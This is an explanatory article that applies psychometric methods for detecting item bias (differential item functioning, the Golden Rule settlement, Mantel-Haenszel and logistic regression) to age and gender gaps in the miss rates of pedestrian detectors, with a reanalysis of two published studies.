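# Testing pedestrian detectors for age and gender bias with differential item functioning

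## Item bias, group differences and how a pedestrian detector is scored

A test question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people from two groups who are equally skilled at what it measures have different chances of answering it correctly. Exam makers look for DIF because a raw difference in pass rates could mean either that one group knows more of the subject or that the question is harder for the other group for reasons unrelated to the subject.

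Engineers face the same kind of problem when they test pedestrian detectors, which are programs that find people in camera images, usually from a vehicle. If a detector misses children more often than adults, the number of misses does not show why. It may be because children are shorter and take up fewer pixels at a given distance. The detector may also do worse on children who are just as visible as adults.

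### Items, traits and groups

An item is a single test question and its scoring rule. A latent trait is a quantity that the test maker wants to measure but cannot observe directly, such as skill in arithmetic. By convention, analysts compare a reference group, which they presume to have an advantage, with a focal group, which they check for a disadvantage (*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, 2026). For detectors, adults or men will be the reference group, and children or women the focal group.

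An item is free of DIF when

P(success | trait, group) = P(success | trait)

where the bar means "given". Once we know a person's level on the trait, learning the person's group does not improve our forecast of the answer. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) gives the same condition in the language of probability theory (responses are independent of group, given the trait) and adds the complication that makes the subject hard: the trait itself may have a different distribution in the two groups. Psychometricians, the statisticians of testing, call a gap that comes from such a real difference in the trait "impact".

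A made-up mathematics test shows the difference between impact and DIF. The reference group speaks the language of the test at home, and the focal group learned it at school. Suppose, for simplicity, that every pupil is either strong or weak in mathematics. On a division problem written only in numbers, strong pupils succeed 90% of the time and weak pupils 40%, whichever group they belong to. If 70% of the reference group and 40% of the focal group are strong, the pass rates are 75% and 60%. The whole 15-point gap is impact, and the problem has no DIF.

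Now suppose the same division is set inside a wordy story. Strong pupils succeed 90% of the time in the reference group and 75% in the focal group; for weak pupils the rates are 40% and 18%. Pupils of equal skill now have unequal chances of success, which is DIF. The raw pass rates are 75% and 41%, and the 34-point gap combines impact and DIF. A raw comparison can also hide DIF. If every pupil in the focal group were strong, both groups would have a 75% pass rate, even though the question would still be harder for focal pupils than for reference pupils of equal skill.

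### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

The penalty in the word problem is larger in percentage points for weak pupils (22) than for strong ones (15), but it is the same in odds. The odds fall to a third of their original value in both groups, from 9:1 to 3:1 for strong pupils and from 2:3 to 2:9 for weak ones. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, therefore drops by about 1.1 at both levels. This is uniform DIF, a disadvantage of constant size in log-odds at every level of the trait. Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of the field, that a constant gap in log-odds generally gives a varying gap in probability, so percentage points are a poor guide to which kind of DIF an item has.

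Suppose that on another question weak pupils answer correctly 40% of the time in both groups, while strong pupils answer correctly 90% of the time in the reference group and 75% in the focal group. The gap in log-odds is zero for weak pupils and 1.1 for strong pupils. A disadvantage like this, whose size changes with the level of the trait, is called non-uniform DIF.

Both kinds fit into one model, which Wallin and Huang use as their starting point. Write θ for the trait. Then

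reference group: log-odds of success = aθ + d

focal group: log-odds of success = (a + γ)θ + d + δ

The discrimination a sets how steeply success rises with the trait, and d sets how easy the item is. The gap between the groups at level θ is δ + γθ. If γ is zero and δ is not, the groups' lines are parallel and the DIF is uniform. If γ is not zero, one line is steeper and the DIF is non-uniform. Some texts, however, reserve "non-uniform" for items on which the advantage passes from one group to the other as ability rises, and *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* uses this narrower definition. The broader definition, which is the useful one for detectors, also covers items whose lines cross far outside the range of people who take the test, so that one group is behind throughout and only the size of its disadvantage varies.

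### Measurement invariance

DIF is a special case of a more general idea. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, adopted a definition that he credits to Mellenbergh. A score is measurement invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all x, w and v

Here x is the observed score, w is the latent trait, v is the variable that defines the groups (such as sex, age or ethnicity), and F is the distribution of scores. A measurement-invariant score depends on the trait in the same way in every group. When an item has only two outcomes, the probability of success determines the whole distribution, so the formula reduces to the no-DIF condition above. DIF is a failure of measurement invariance in a single item. It may not show up in a total score, because items that favour opposite groups can cancel each other out.

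Invariance is always relative to a particular division of people. Meredith warns that a measure can be invariant between the sexes but not once each sex is split by age. A detector that treats women and men alike could still treat girls and boys differently, or girls and women. He also calls invariance an idealization that nobody can conclusively establish in practice, so a test that finds no DIF does not prove that invariance holds.

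### Boxes, overlap and misses

In *Pedestrian Detection*, Dollár, Wojek and colleagues set out a scoring procedure that researchers still largely follow. Human annotators draw a box around each pedestrian in a set of test images. The detector then returns its own boxes for the same images, each with a confidence score. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) use scores from 0 to 1 and discard every predicted box that scores below a chosen threshold.

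The scoring program then matches predicted boxes to labelled boxes, starting with the most confident prediction. Two boxes can match only if the area they share is large enough, usually at least 50% of the total area they cover together. Each prediction is matched to the labelled box it overlaps most, and no box can match twice. Unmatched predictions count as false positives, and unmatched labelled boxes count as misses.

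The 50% rule allows some error in a box's position, but less when the pedestrian appears small in the image. If a labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover together. That is an overlap of 60%, so the pedestrian counts as found. If both boxes are half as wide and half as high but the error is still 10 pixels, the overlap falls to 33%. The pedestrian then counts as missed, and the prediction counts as a false positive.

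The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of labelled pedestrians, and testers can calculate it separately for any group identified in the labels. Khoshkdahan and colleagues note that false positives can't be compared by group in this way, because a false detection, such as a box around a lamp post, has no age or gender. The miss rate also depends on the confidence threshold. A lower threshold keeps more predictions, which usually means fewer misses and more false positives, so Dollár and colleagues plot the miss rate against the number of false positives per image over a range of thresholds.

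One more quantity matters for comparing groups: box height, the height in pixels of the rectangle around a pedestrian. For a simple camera it follows from geometry,

h ≈ Hf/d

where H is the person's real height, d the distance to the camera (unrelated to the d of the item model) and f the focal length expressed in pixels, about 1,000 for the camera that Dollár and colleagues used. At 30 metres an adult of 1.8 metres has a box 60 pixels high, and a child of 1.2 metres has one of 40 pixels. To give the child a 60-pixel box as well, we would have to bring the child 10 metres closer. Height is a steadier measure of size than width, which changes as people swing their arms and legs.

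However, box height leaves out a good deal, including occlusion and contrast. When a parked car hides someone's legs, the annotators in this procedure estimate where the legs are and draw a box around the whole person, with a second box for the visible part. The full box is as tall as it would be if the legs were visible. Similarly, a person standing against a grey wall gets a box of the same height whether their coat is grey or yellow.

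### The pedestrian as examinee

Applying DIF to pedestrian detection means treating each labelled pedestrian as an examinee and the detector, at a fixed confidence threshold, as the item. Detecting a pedestrian counts as a right answer and missing one as a wrong answer. The trait is the pedestrian's visual signal, meaning the information about that person that reaches the camera image (size in pixels, contrast, visible body parts). Research on algorithmic fairness usually assigns the roles this way. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that such research treats models as measuring instruments and humans as the subjects, whereas benchmark evaluations treat AI models as the examinees.

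The analogy with exams is imperfect in two ways, one of which concerns what follows from finding a group difference. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), written for the American exam maker Educational Testing Service, says that DIF is not the same as bias, because fairness depends on what a question is for. Women taking a licensing test for nurses may find a question about breast cancer easier than men with the same score do. The question is fair there, since every nurse ought to know the answer, but might be unfair on a test of general knowledge. Impact is usually not the fault of the question. A pedestrian detector, however, is meant to find everybody, and a child it misses because the image has too few pixels is in as much danger as a child it misses for any other reason. Separating impact from DIF helps to locate the cause of a gap but does not make either part acceptable.

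The other difference is that an exam has many items. Exam makers commonly use the total score as the matching variable, which means they compare answers between members of the two groups who have similar total scores. A single detector that passes or fails each pedestrian once provides no total score, so the matching variable has to come from something other than the detector's results. Box height is an obvious candidate.

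A poor matching variable can make DIF appear where there is none. Zieky's example is a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. Pupils with the same total score are roughly equal in algebra but may differ considerably in geometry, so the geometry questions can show DIF without being unfair. Wallin and Huang explain that the success rate at a given value of the matching variable is an average over everything else that affects success, and that this average can differ between groups even when the item works the same way for both. If children with 60-pixel boxes stand behind parked cars more often than adults with boxes of the same size, a detector without DIF will appear to have it.

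### Three accounts of a child-adult gap

A detector could miss more children than adults for three reasons, each corresponding to one part of the item model.

1. *Less signal reaches the camera.* Children are smaller in the image, and an obstacle of a given height hides more of them. The detector responds to a given amount of signal in the same way for both groups, so δ and γ are zero, and the gap is pure impact.
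2. *The detector does worse on children at equal signal, by a constant amount.* The line for children runs parallel to the line for adults and below it. This is uniform DIF, with δ negative.
3. *The detector's response rises less steeply with signal for children.* Its features, the visual patterns that it extracts from the image, capture less of what a child's picture contains, so each extra bit of signal improves a child's chances less than an adult's. This is non-uniform DIF, with γ negative.

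Invented detection rates show how these would look to someone who could measure signal perfectly:

| Signal | Adults | Children: less signal only | Children: constant penalty | Children: flatter response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Medium | 80% | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| Strong | 94% | 94% | 89% | 80% |

Under the constant penalty, the odds for children are half those for adults in every row, but the gap in percentage points shrinks from 17 to 5 as the signal improves. With the flatter response, the gap grows from zero at weak signal to 14 points at strong signal, so a sharper camera would help children less than adults. The two columns agree at medium signal, so a researcher who compared children and adults only at that level would find DIF but could not tell which kind it was.

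If children are missed more often only because they offer less signal, the gap appears in the overall miss rates but disappears when children and adults with the same signal level are compared. Suppose 20% of adults offer weak signal, 40% medium and 40% strong, while the shares for children are 50%, 30% and 20%. The overall miss rates could then be 20% for adults and 32% for children, even though the detection rates for the two groups are equal at each signal level.

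The three can also occur together, and the share of the gap that belongs to each then depends on the order in which we count them. If the children in this example also have the flatter response, their miss rate rises to 39%, which is 19 points above the adults' 20%. Counting the weaker signal first attributes 12 of those points to it and 7 to the flatter response. If we instead start with the flatter response and keep the adults' signal, the miss rate goes from 20% to 31%, which leaves only 8 points for the weaker signal.

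Without a measure of signal, we can't even tell whether children offer less signal or face a constant penalty. Wallin and Huang show why in general terms. Under a constant penalty, the log-odds for children are aθ + d + δ. If every child offers c more signal than we thought and the penalty is heavier by ac, the log-odds become a(θ + c) + d + δ − ac, which is the same number. Both descriptions predict the same hits and misses for every child, so we can't decide between them however many detections we collect from this one detector.

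The scale has to be fixed from outside, using what psychometricians call an anchor. An anchor is an item or outside measure that the analyst assumes works equally in both groups. If it actually favours one group, the scale will be wrong, and the error will carry into every comparison based on it.

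## The Golden Rule settlement: why exam makers stopped comparing raw pass rates

In November 1984 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the largest exam maker in the United States, agreed to choose questions for an Illinois licensing exam by comparing how often black and white candidates answered them correctly, with no anchor or matching variable. Just over two years later the president of ETS publicly said he regretted the agreement, and in the same year ETS began using DIF statistics on similar exams in other states.

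### The lawsuit and the rule

Illinois introduced a new ETS exam for insurance agents in late 1975. J. Patrick Rooney, chief executive of the Golden Rule Insurance Company, later said that only about 31% of candidates passed at first, compared with 60–70% on the previous exam. *Conceptualizations of Test Bias and Adverse Impact* (Tesh, 1990) retells his account. After ETS changed the exam in May 1976, the overall pass rate rose to 70–75%, but neither ETS nor the state recorded results by race. That summer, Golden Rule and five people who had failed the exam sued ETS and the state's director of insurance, alleging that the exam was racially biased and tested things an agent did not need to know.

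A trial court dismissed the case twice, an appeal court revived it in 1980, and the parties settled on 20 November 1984, so no court ruled on whether the exam was biased. *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit* (Toch, 1984) reported that ETS paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. The terms were to run for seven years and required ETS to publish results by race. In 1985, 83% of white candidates and 59% of black candidates passed the life insurance exam, and 74% and 41% passed the accident and health exam. These figures come from *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* (Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt, 1989), the fullest defence of the settlement. Shapiro had been Golden Rule's consultant on the case, and Slutsky and Watt were partners in the law firm that represented the company.

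Under the settlement, ETS had to sort its questions into two types. A question was Type I if at least 40% of black candidates, of white candidates and of all candidates together answered it correctly, and the black and white rates differed by no more than 15 percentage points. Every other question was Type II. ETS had to use Type I questions first, starting with those that had the smallest gaps, and use Type II questions only when Type I ran out. It had to do this separately within each content area, so it could not shrink the gap by dropping a topic. Because the limits allowed for sampling error, a question that 1,000 people had answered could show a gap of about 20 points and still count as Type I.

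By October 1985, legislators in five states had introduced bills to adopt the Golden Rule procedure, according to Education Week (1985), and a settlement over teacher exams in Alabama set the preferred gap at 5 points. In January 1987, Gregory Anrig, the president of ETS, said he had "made a mistake" in agreeing to the rule, which ETS had intended only for the two Illinois exams.

### Why a small raw gap is a poor guide

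The main objection was that the rule treats impact as if it were bias. ETS's lawyer had already called it "an unwarranted inferential leap" to conclude from unequal results that a test is biased. Tesh points out that by the same reasoning a tape measure would be biased against women, who are shorter than men on average.

Some arithmetic shows what goes wrong. Take again the made-up mathematics test on which 70% of the reference group and 40% of the focal group are strong pupils. For a question without DIF,

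raw gap = (0.70 − 0.40) × (success rate of strong pupils − success rate of weak pupils)

The better a question separates strong pupils from weak ones, the larger its raw gap. Three invented questions show the effect on selection:

| Question | Strong pupils, reference / focal | Weak pupils, reference / focal | Pass rates, reference / focal | Raw gap | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, no DIF | 95% / 95% | 25% / 25% | 74% / 53% | 21 points | II |
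| Blunt, no DIF | 70% / 70% | 60% / 60% | 67% / 64% | 3 points | I |
| Blunt, with DIF | 70% / 60% | 60% / 50% | 67% / 54% | 13 points | I |

An exam maker following the rule would use the sharp question last, after the question with DIF. Yet the sharp question is the most informative, and equally skilled pupils from different groups are equally likely to answer it correctly.

Linn and Drasgow (1987), in *Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction*, tried the rule on questions from the Scholastic Aptitude Test, the American college entrance exam. They concluded that it was ineffective at detecting biased questions and might make tests less reliable and less valid. Tesh found similar problems using 1,807 Georgia pupils' answers to four reading and mathematics tests. Keeping only the questions that met the rule narrowed the gap between the average scores of black and white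 pupils, but Tesh found no consistent reduction in bias. The shortened tests were also less reliable and predicted later scores less well. Tesh's trial was harsher than the procedure in the settlement, because Tesh could only delete questions from finished tests, whereas ETS was supposed to write and try out new ones.

Anyone who picks a pedestrian detector by its raw gap between children and adults runs the same risk. In the made-up street population described earlier, a detector without DIF missed 20% of adults and 32% of children. A second detector that finds 50% of pedestrians with weak signal, 55% with medium signal and 60% with strong signal would miss 44% of adults and 46.5% of children. Its gap is 2.5 points instead of 12, but it misses more people in both groups.

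### The case for the rule

Shapiro and colleagues reply that the settlement assumed nothing about bias. They think that if two questions cover the same material at the same level, fairness requires using the one with the smaller racial gap, whatever causes the gap. They also accuse Linn and Drasgow of assuming a difference in underlying ability between black and white candidates that nobody can demonstrate.

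They could also point to a rise in black pass rates between 1985 and 1987. Among candidates with the same level of education, these rates rose by 4.5 standard deviations, far more than chance would explain, while white pass rates hardly changed. Anrig had written in 1987 that the rule did not seem to have narrowed the gap, but that year's figures were not due until May 1988. The new exams also looked as sound as the old ones, since answers to individual questions correlated with total scores about as strongly as before.

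This is decent evidence that ETS could narrow the gap without damaging the exam. It is weaker evidence for the rule itself, because Shapiro and colleagues complain that ETS gave the rule low priority. ETS still required a minimum correlation with the total score and a set spread of difficulty, which would have kept out many of the questions that the rule favours but that poorly separate strong candidates from weak ones. The 1987 candidates were also different people from those of 1985, and matching them on three levels of education leaves room for many other differences. ThinkAdvisor's *group criticizes agent licensing programs* (2009) reported that, twenty-five years after the settlement, an interest group still found "double-digit racial disparities" in pass rates on state life insurance exams.

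Tesh describes a middle position held by the psychometrician Lloyd Bond. Bond thought the fixed cut-offs of 40% and 15 points were the mistake, but he didn't object to weighing fairness when choosing between questions. That seems right to me only when the questions are equally informative, and a raw gap in pass rates can't show whether they are.

### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

ETS preferred to compare people who had the same total score. It borrowed the method from Mantel and Haenszel, who had published it in 1959 for studies of disease.

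The analyst first sorts candidates into bands by total score. Each band then gets a 2×2 table of group against outcome. Here are invented results for one question, with 500 people in each group and each row holding one 2×2 table:

| Score band | Reference group, right / wrong | Focal group, right / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 / 60 | 60 / 140 | 1.56 |
| Middle | 140 / 60 | 120 / 80 | 1.56 |
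| High | 180 / 20 | 85 / 15 | 1.59 |

Overall, 72% of the reference group and 53% of the focal group answered correctly, a raw gap of 19 points. Within the bands, the gaps were 10, 10 and 5 points.

Let A and B be the numbers of right and wrong answers from the reference group in a band, C and D the same for the focal group, and N the total. The odds ratio in that band is AD/BC. To get one figure for the whole question, the procedure pools the bands into a common odds ratio:

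α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

where Σ means adding up over the bands. For this question the sums are 55.7 and 35.7, so α is 1.56. Among people with similar total scores, the odds of a right answer are about 1.56 times as high in the reference group.

The next step is to check whether chance could have produced this. If group made no difference within a band, we would expect the reference group to give (A + B)(A + C)/N right answers there. Over the three bands that comes to 340, and the actual number is 360. The test statistic is

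χ² = (|ΣA − Σ expected A| − 0.5)² / Σ variance

and the variance in each band is (A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D) / (N²(N − 1)). The result here is 8.5, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

Finally, ETS converts the odds ratio to its own scale of question difficulty:

MH D-DIF = −2.35 ln(α)

Zero means no DIF, and a negative value means the question is harder for the focal group. This question scores −1.05. Ignoring the sign, values below 1 are class A (negligible), values from 1 up to 1.5 are class B (moderate), and values of 1.5 or more are class C (large). The boundaries correspond to odds ratios of 1.53 and 1.89. If reference group members have a 50% chance of answering correctly, focal group members with the same total score have a chance of just under 40% at the lower boundary and about 35% at the upper one.

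Analysts need the classes as well as the significance test because, with enough candidates, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. But in small samples, a question without DIF can fall into class C by chance.

### When the total score is itself unfair

Shapiro and colleagues raised a serious objection to matching candidates by total score, which is itself the sum of the answers to the questions under suspicion. Suppose that every question on a test makes the focal group lose a tenth of its right answers. A focal candidate who knows enough to score 80 then scores 72, and the procedure compares that candidate with a reference candidate who knows only enough for 72. The two do equally well on each question, so the analysis finds no DIF on any of them.

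Analysts often remove the flagged questions from the total score and match people again. This helps if only a few questions are at fault, but not if all the questions share the same fault. Shapiro and colleagues are right about this limit, which is another form of the anchor problem. Their own rule doesn't solve it either, because a raw gap doesn't distinguish a shared fault from a difference in knowledge.

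The objection is weaker for pedestrian detectors. We match pedestrians on box height, which comes from human annotators, so a detector that does badly on children does not change the heights we use for matching.

### Logistic regression

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure suits uniform DIF. If a question favours the reference group in the low bands and the focal group in the high ones, the odds ratios can pool to about 1 and hide both effects. Logistic regression deals with this by fitting one equation to everybody:

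log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁M + β₂G + β₃MG

M is the matching variable, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. This is the earlier two-line model with an observed score M in place of the trait θ. β₂ corresponds to δ, and β₃ to γ.

A nonzero β₃, the coefficient of the interaction term MG, indicates non-uniform DIF. If β₃ is zero, a nonzero β₂ indicates uniform DIF. To test a term, analysts fit the equation with and without it and check whether leaving it out makes the fit significantly worse. They usually test β₃ first, because if it differs from zero, β₂ is only the gap between groups at M = 0. If M were box height in raw pixels, that would be the gap for a pedestrian zero pixels tall, so it makes sense to measure M from its average.

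Logistic regression doesn't need bands, but it assumes that log-odds rise in a straight line with M. If the true relation is curved and the groups differ in their typical M, the regression can show a false interaction.

### Putting the methods on one scale

Because each method has its own measures of size, the same item can be negligible on one and large on another. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* tries to fix this with simulated tests in 1,008 settings, each repeated 1,000 times. It keeps the MH D-DIF cut-offs of 1 and 1.5 as the standard and adjusts the others to agree with them:

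| Measure | Older cut-offs (moderate / large) | Proposed cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| MH D-DIF | 1 / 1.5 | unchanged |
| 2.35 × β₂, from the equation without the interaction | 1 / 1.5 | unchanged |
| Rise in R² from adding the group term (uniform DIF) | 0.035 / 0.07 | 0.010 / 0.021 |
| Rise in R² from adding the interaction (non-uniform DIF) | 0.035 / 0.07 | 0.002 / 0.008 |
| Average gap at equal scores, in percentage points | 5 / 10 | 8.4 / 11.6 |

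R² here measures how well the equation predicts the answers. The old R² cut-offs were far too lenient and put only 27% of the simulated items with uniform DIF in the right class, while the new ones put 63% there. For non-uniform DIF, the figure rises from 9% to 42%, which is still poor. The significance test also misses 47% of the items with non-uniform DIF, against 24% of those with uniform DIF. Small samples cause much of the trouble, and the paper recommends using R² for non-uniform DIF only with at least 500 people. A flatter response to children would therefore be harder to detect than a constant penalty.

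The paper also compares age groups using a health survey of 180,553 adolescents. Among those with an average total score for health complaints, 83% of 15-year-olds and 70% of 11-year-olds reported difficulty sleeping. Under the older cut-offs, the rating of this age difference ranged from negligible to large. The rating still depends on the measure under the new cut-offs. It remains large by the measures based on odds, but is moderate by the rise in R² and negligible by one version of the average gap.

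### From a flagged item to a judgement of bias

When a question has a high DIF value, ETS sends it to reviewers, who look for the cause and decide whether to keep the question. The DIF value doesn't show whether the cause belongs in the test. That depends on the test's purpose, as with the nurses' question about breast cancer.

The wordy division problem from the earlier example has an MH D-DIF of about −2.6, well within class C. Reviewers should remove it from a mathematics test, which isn't meant to measure skill in reading stories, but the same problem with the same value might be entirely fair on an exam for a job that involves calculating from written instructions.

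Shapiro and colleagues call this review subjective and without standards, and say that experts often cannot tell from reading a question why one group does worse on it. An automatic rule avoids that problem. Their complaint has some merit, since a reviewer who finds no explanation may let the question through. Exam makers could address this by replacing any class C question whose group difference nobody can explain, provided they have an equally informative question on the same topic. That would keep the automatic part of the Golden Rule but apply it to matched comparisons.

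A test without biased questions can still be unfair. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026) notes that the American testing profession's standards treat freedom from measurement bias as one of four views of fairness. The others concern how test takers are treated, whether they have access to what the test measures, and whether the scores are interpreted and used validly.

Exam reviewers can look for an awkward word in a question, but engineers can't inspect a neural network that way. To find out why a detector does worse on children than on adults, they have to vary one thing about the images at a time and see whether the gap changes.

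## Eight detectors and 591 labelled children: what a raw miss-rate gap can show

Two studies of age and gender bias in pedestrian detectors compare raw miss rates, much as the Golden Rule compared raw pass rates. The later study includes enough children to rule out chance as the cause of the gap between children and adults. Neither study compares children with adults who appear the same size in the image.

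### Thirty-three detectors and about 41 children

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, used the published results of 33 detectors on one set of test photographs to calculate how often each detector missed children, adults, women and men. Brandão labelled everyone in the photographs, which were taken in streets and other urban places, by hand and counted people as children if they had not reached puberty. Of the 589 boxes used in the comparison, 37% contained female people and 7%, or about 41, contained children.

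Of the 33 detectors, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all of the best 24. The average gap was 4 percentage points over all 33 and 7 points over the best 24. Of the 33, 24 missed women slightly more often than men, but the average gap was only 1 point.

Brandão tested these gaps for significance with the Wilcoxon rank-sum test. For age, this test ranks the 33 miss rates for children and the 33 for adults together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. The p-value was 0.043 for age and 0.27 for gender, so only the age gap was significant at the 5% level.

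The sample in this test is the detectors, so a low p-value is evidence that detectors of this kind tend to do worse on these particular 41 children. It is very weak evidence about other children. If one child is sitting on the ground and every detector misses her, all 33 miss rates go up by about 2.4 points, so the average gap of 4 points is equivalent to missing fewer than two children.

The result for gender also depends on the choice of test. The rank-sum test ignores that each detector has two rates, one for each group. If we count which group did worse in each of the 33 pairs and treat each outcome as a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 9 has a probability of about 0.014, which would make the gender gap significant. But the coin-toss test isn't reliable either, because all 33 detectors were tested on the same people and many use similar features, so their results aren't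 independent.

Brandão suggests two causes for the age gap. Training images contain few children, so detectors may have learned mainly what adults look like. Children are also smaller and more varied in posture, since they run, play and bend down to pick things up. The shortage of children in training images would produce DIF. Small size would produce impact, and posture could produce either, depending on whether we count it as part of the visual signal.

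### A larger test with four datasets

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used images from vehicle-mounted cameras in four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100k, an American collection. Two annotators independently labelled each pedestrian as male or female and as child or adult, and an arbitrator helped them settle disagreements. The labelled pedestrians included 19,524 adults and 591 children, or about 33 adults for every child.

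Li and colleagues then ran eight neural-network detectors that other researchers had already trained. The first four in this table find many kinds of object, and the other four specialise in pedestrians. The columns give miss rates, except for the last, which gives the difference between children and adults in percentage points:

| Detector | Male | Female | Adults | Children | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
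| YOLOX | 9.8% | 10.5% | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | 10.7% | 12.6% | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.8% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| ALFNet | 30.9% | 32.9% | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 |
| CSP | 33.5% | 35.3% | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| MGAN | 29.8% | 31.0% | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 |
| PRNet | 40.3% | 41.6% | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |

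On average the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of 20.14 points. Children had the higher miss rate in all 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and the difference was significant in 30 of them.

The significance test here treats pedestrians as the sample. For Faster R-CNN, the gap is about 21 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The 30 significant results are not independent, though, because all eight detectors were tested on the same children. The test also assumes that pedestrians are independent, but two children crossing the road together are in the same light and at about the same distance from the camera.

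The table also shows that choosing the detector with the smallest raw gap can mean choosing one that misses more children. CSP has the smallest gap but misses half of all children, while Faster R-CNN, whose gap is 8 points larger, misses about a quarter. Similarly, Brandão found that the most accurate of the 33 detectors missed children almost twice as often as adults but still detected more children than the runner-up.

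Li and colleagues also checked whether the shortage of children could have distorted the result. They drew random samples of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the adults, kept all the children and recalculated the gap. It hardly changed, staying between 20.7 and 20.9 points for Faster R-CNN. We should expect this whatever the cause of the gap, because a random fifth of the adults will have about the same box heights and miss rate as the rest. To learn whether size explains the gap, they would have had to pick adults whose boxes were as small as the children's.

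### How far to trust the age labels

The two annotators agreed well. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.83 to 0.93 for age and from 0.80 to 0.87 for gender.

However, children are so rare in these images that a few disagreements about age can affect the results. CityPersons has 233 children among 4,801 people, and kappa for age was 0.847. If both annotators labelled about the same share of people as children, they must have disagreed about roughly 68 people, more than a quarter of the number of children. The doubtful cases were probably small or dim figures, which detectors also tend to miss, so the arbitrated decisions about them could have noticeably shifted the miss rate for children while hardly changing the rate for adults. I doubt this could account for a 20-point gap, but it could affect a smaller gap that remains after matching.

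### What the box sizes can explain

Both studies tried to limit the effect of size by leaving out pedestrians who were far away or heavily hidden. Li and colleagues labelled only people with little or no occlusion whose bounding boxes were at least 50 pixels high, partly because annotators can't reliably judge the age of smaller figures.

Setting a minimum box height doesn't match adults and children on height, because above 50 pixels the typical adult can still have a much taller box than the typical child. The minimum also removes children at distances where it keeps adults. With the earlier example camera, a 1.8-metre adult has a 50-pixel box at 36 metres and a 1.2-metre child has one at 24 metres, so at 30 metres the comparison includes the adult but excludes the child.

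Li and colleagues think small boxes may explain the age gap. In support, they plot box sizes for children and adults, and for detected and missed pedestrians. The boxes stay below 400 pixels in height and 200 in width both for children and for missed pedestrians.

The explanation is plausible because detectors are known to struggle with small pedestrians, but the plots would look much the same if the detectors did worse on children of every size. Children would then make up a larger share of the misses, and the missed boxes would tend to be small because children are small. We need each pedestrian's age, box height and outcome to choose between the two explanations.

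### The gender gap by day and by night

Across all images, the eight detectors missed an average of 20.32% of male and 21.52% of female pedestrians, a difference that was not significant. By day the rates were 17.24% and 17.32%, a gap of 0.09 percentage points before rounding. At night they were 33.20% and 36.57%, a gap of 3.37 points. All eight detectors missed women more often than men at night, and the difference was significant for six of them.

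Misses are more common at night, which leaves more room for a difference in percentage points, but ALFNet's results count against this as the only reason the gap appears then. ALFNet already missed about 24% of both sexes by day, a rate high enough for a gap to show. At night it missed 57% of men and 63% of women. Men's odds of being detected were about equal to women's by day and about 1.3 times as high at night.

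The night-time gap could have several causes. Women are shorter on average, although that is just as true by day. At night they might have worn darker clothes than men or walked in less well-lit places. Li and colleagues did not match men and women on height, clothing or lighting, so the gap could be impact, DIF or a mixture. Matching on box height would not separate impact from DIF, since box height does not reflect clothing or lighting.

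The gender comparison also leaves out many people, because 20,115 have an age label but only 16,070 have a gender label, presumably because the annotators could not tell the sex of the others. In the table, the miss rate for adults is higher than the rates for both male and female pedestrians, which would be impossible if all three columns covered the same people, apart from the few children. If everyone with a gender label also has an age label, the published rates imply that the average detector missed about 38% of the 4,045 people without a gender label, compared with 21% of those with one.

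In EuroCity-Night, 39% of the people with an age label have no gender label, compared with 13% in CityPersons. The night-time gap therefore comes largely from people whose sex was recognisable in the dark. The gap could be larger or smaller among the rest, who were harder to see. Neither study reports results for girls and boys separately, so we can't tell whether the detectors work equally well for both.

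### From the raw gap to an odds ratio

Faster R-CNN missed 5.24% of adults and 26.06% of children. The odds of detection were therefore about 18.1 to 1 for adults and 2.8 to 1 for children, an odds ratio of 6.4. On the scale ETS uses for exam questions, this would be an MH D-DIF of about −4.35, nearly three times the threshold for large DIF.

The figure of −4.35 comes from comparing children and adults without matching them, so it is not evidence of DIF. A detector that responded to both groups in the same way could produce the same figure if enough of the children had small boxes.

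The published figures do allow one crude form of matching, by time of day. Every night-time miss rate for children is a whole number of children out of 71, and the rates for adults imply that there were about 5,110 adults at night. From these we can reconstruct the two bands for Faster R-CNN, though the adult counts may be off by ten or so:

| Time | Adults, found / missed | Children, found / missed | Odds ratio |
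|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 13,765 / 649 | 390 / 130 | 7.1 |
| Night | 4,735 / 375 | 47 / 24 | 6.4 |

After matching, the common odds ratio is 7.0 and MH D-DIF is about −4.6. The raw comparison slightly understated the children's disadvantage because 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children appear at night, when detectors miss more people of any age. The effect is stronger for ALFNet, whose overall age gap of 16.9 points is smaller than both its gap by day (22.9) and its gap at night (18.0).

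Matching on box height would probably have a much larger effect in the opposite direction, because more of the children have small boxes. We cannot calculate from the published averages how much of the 7.0 would remain.

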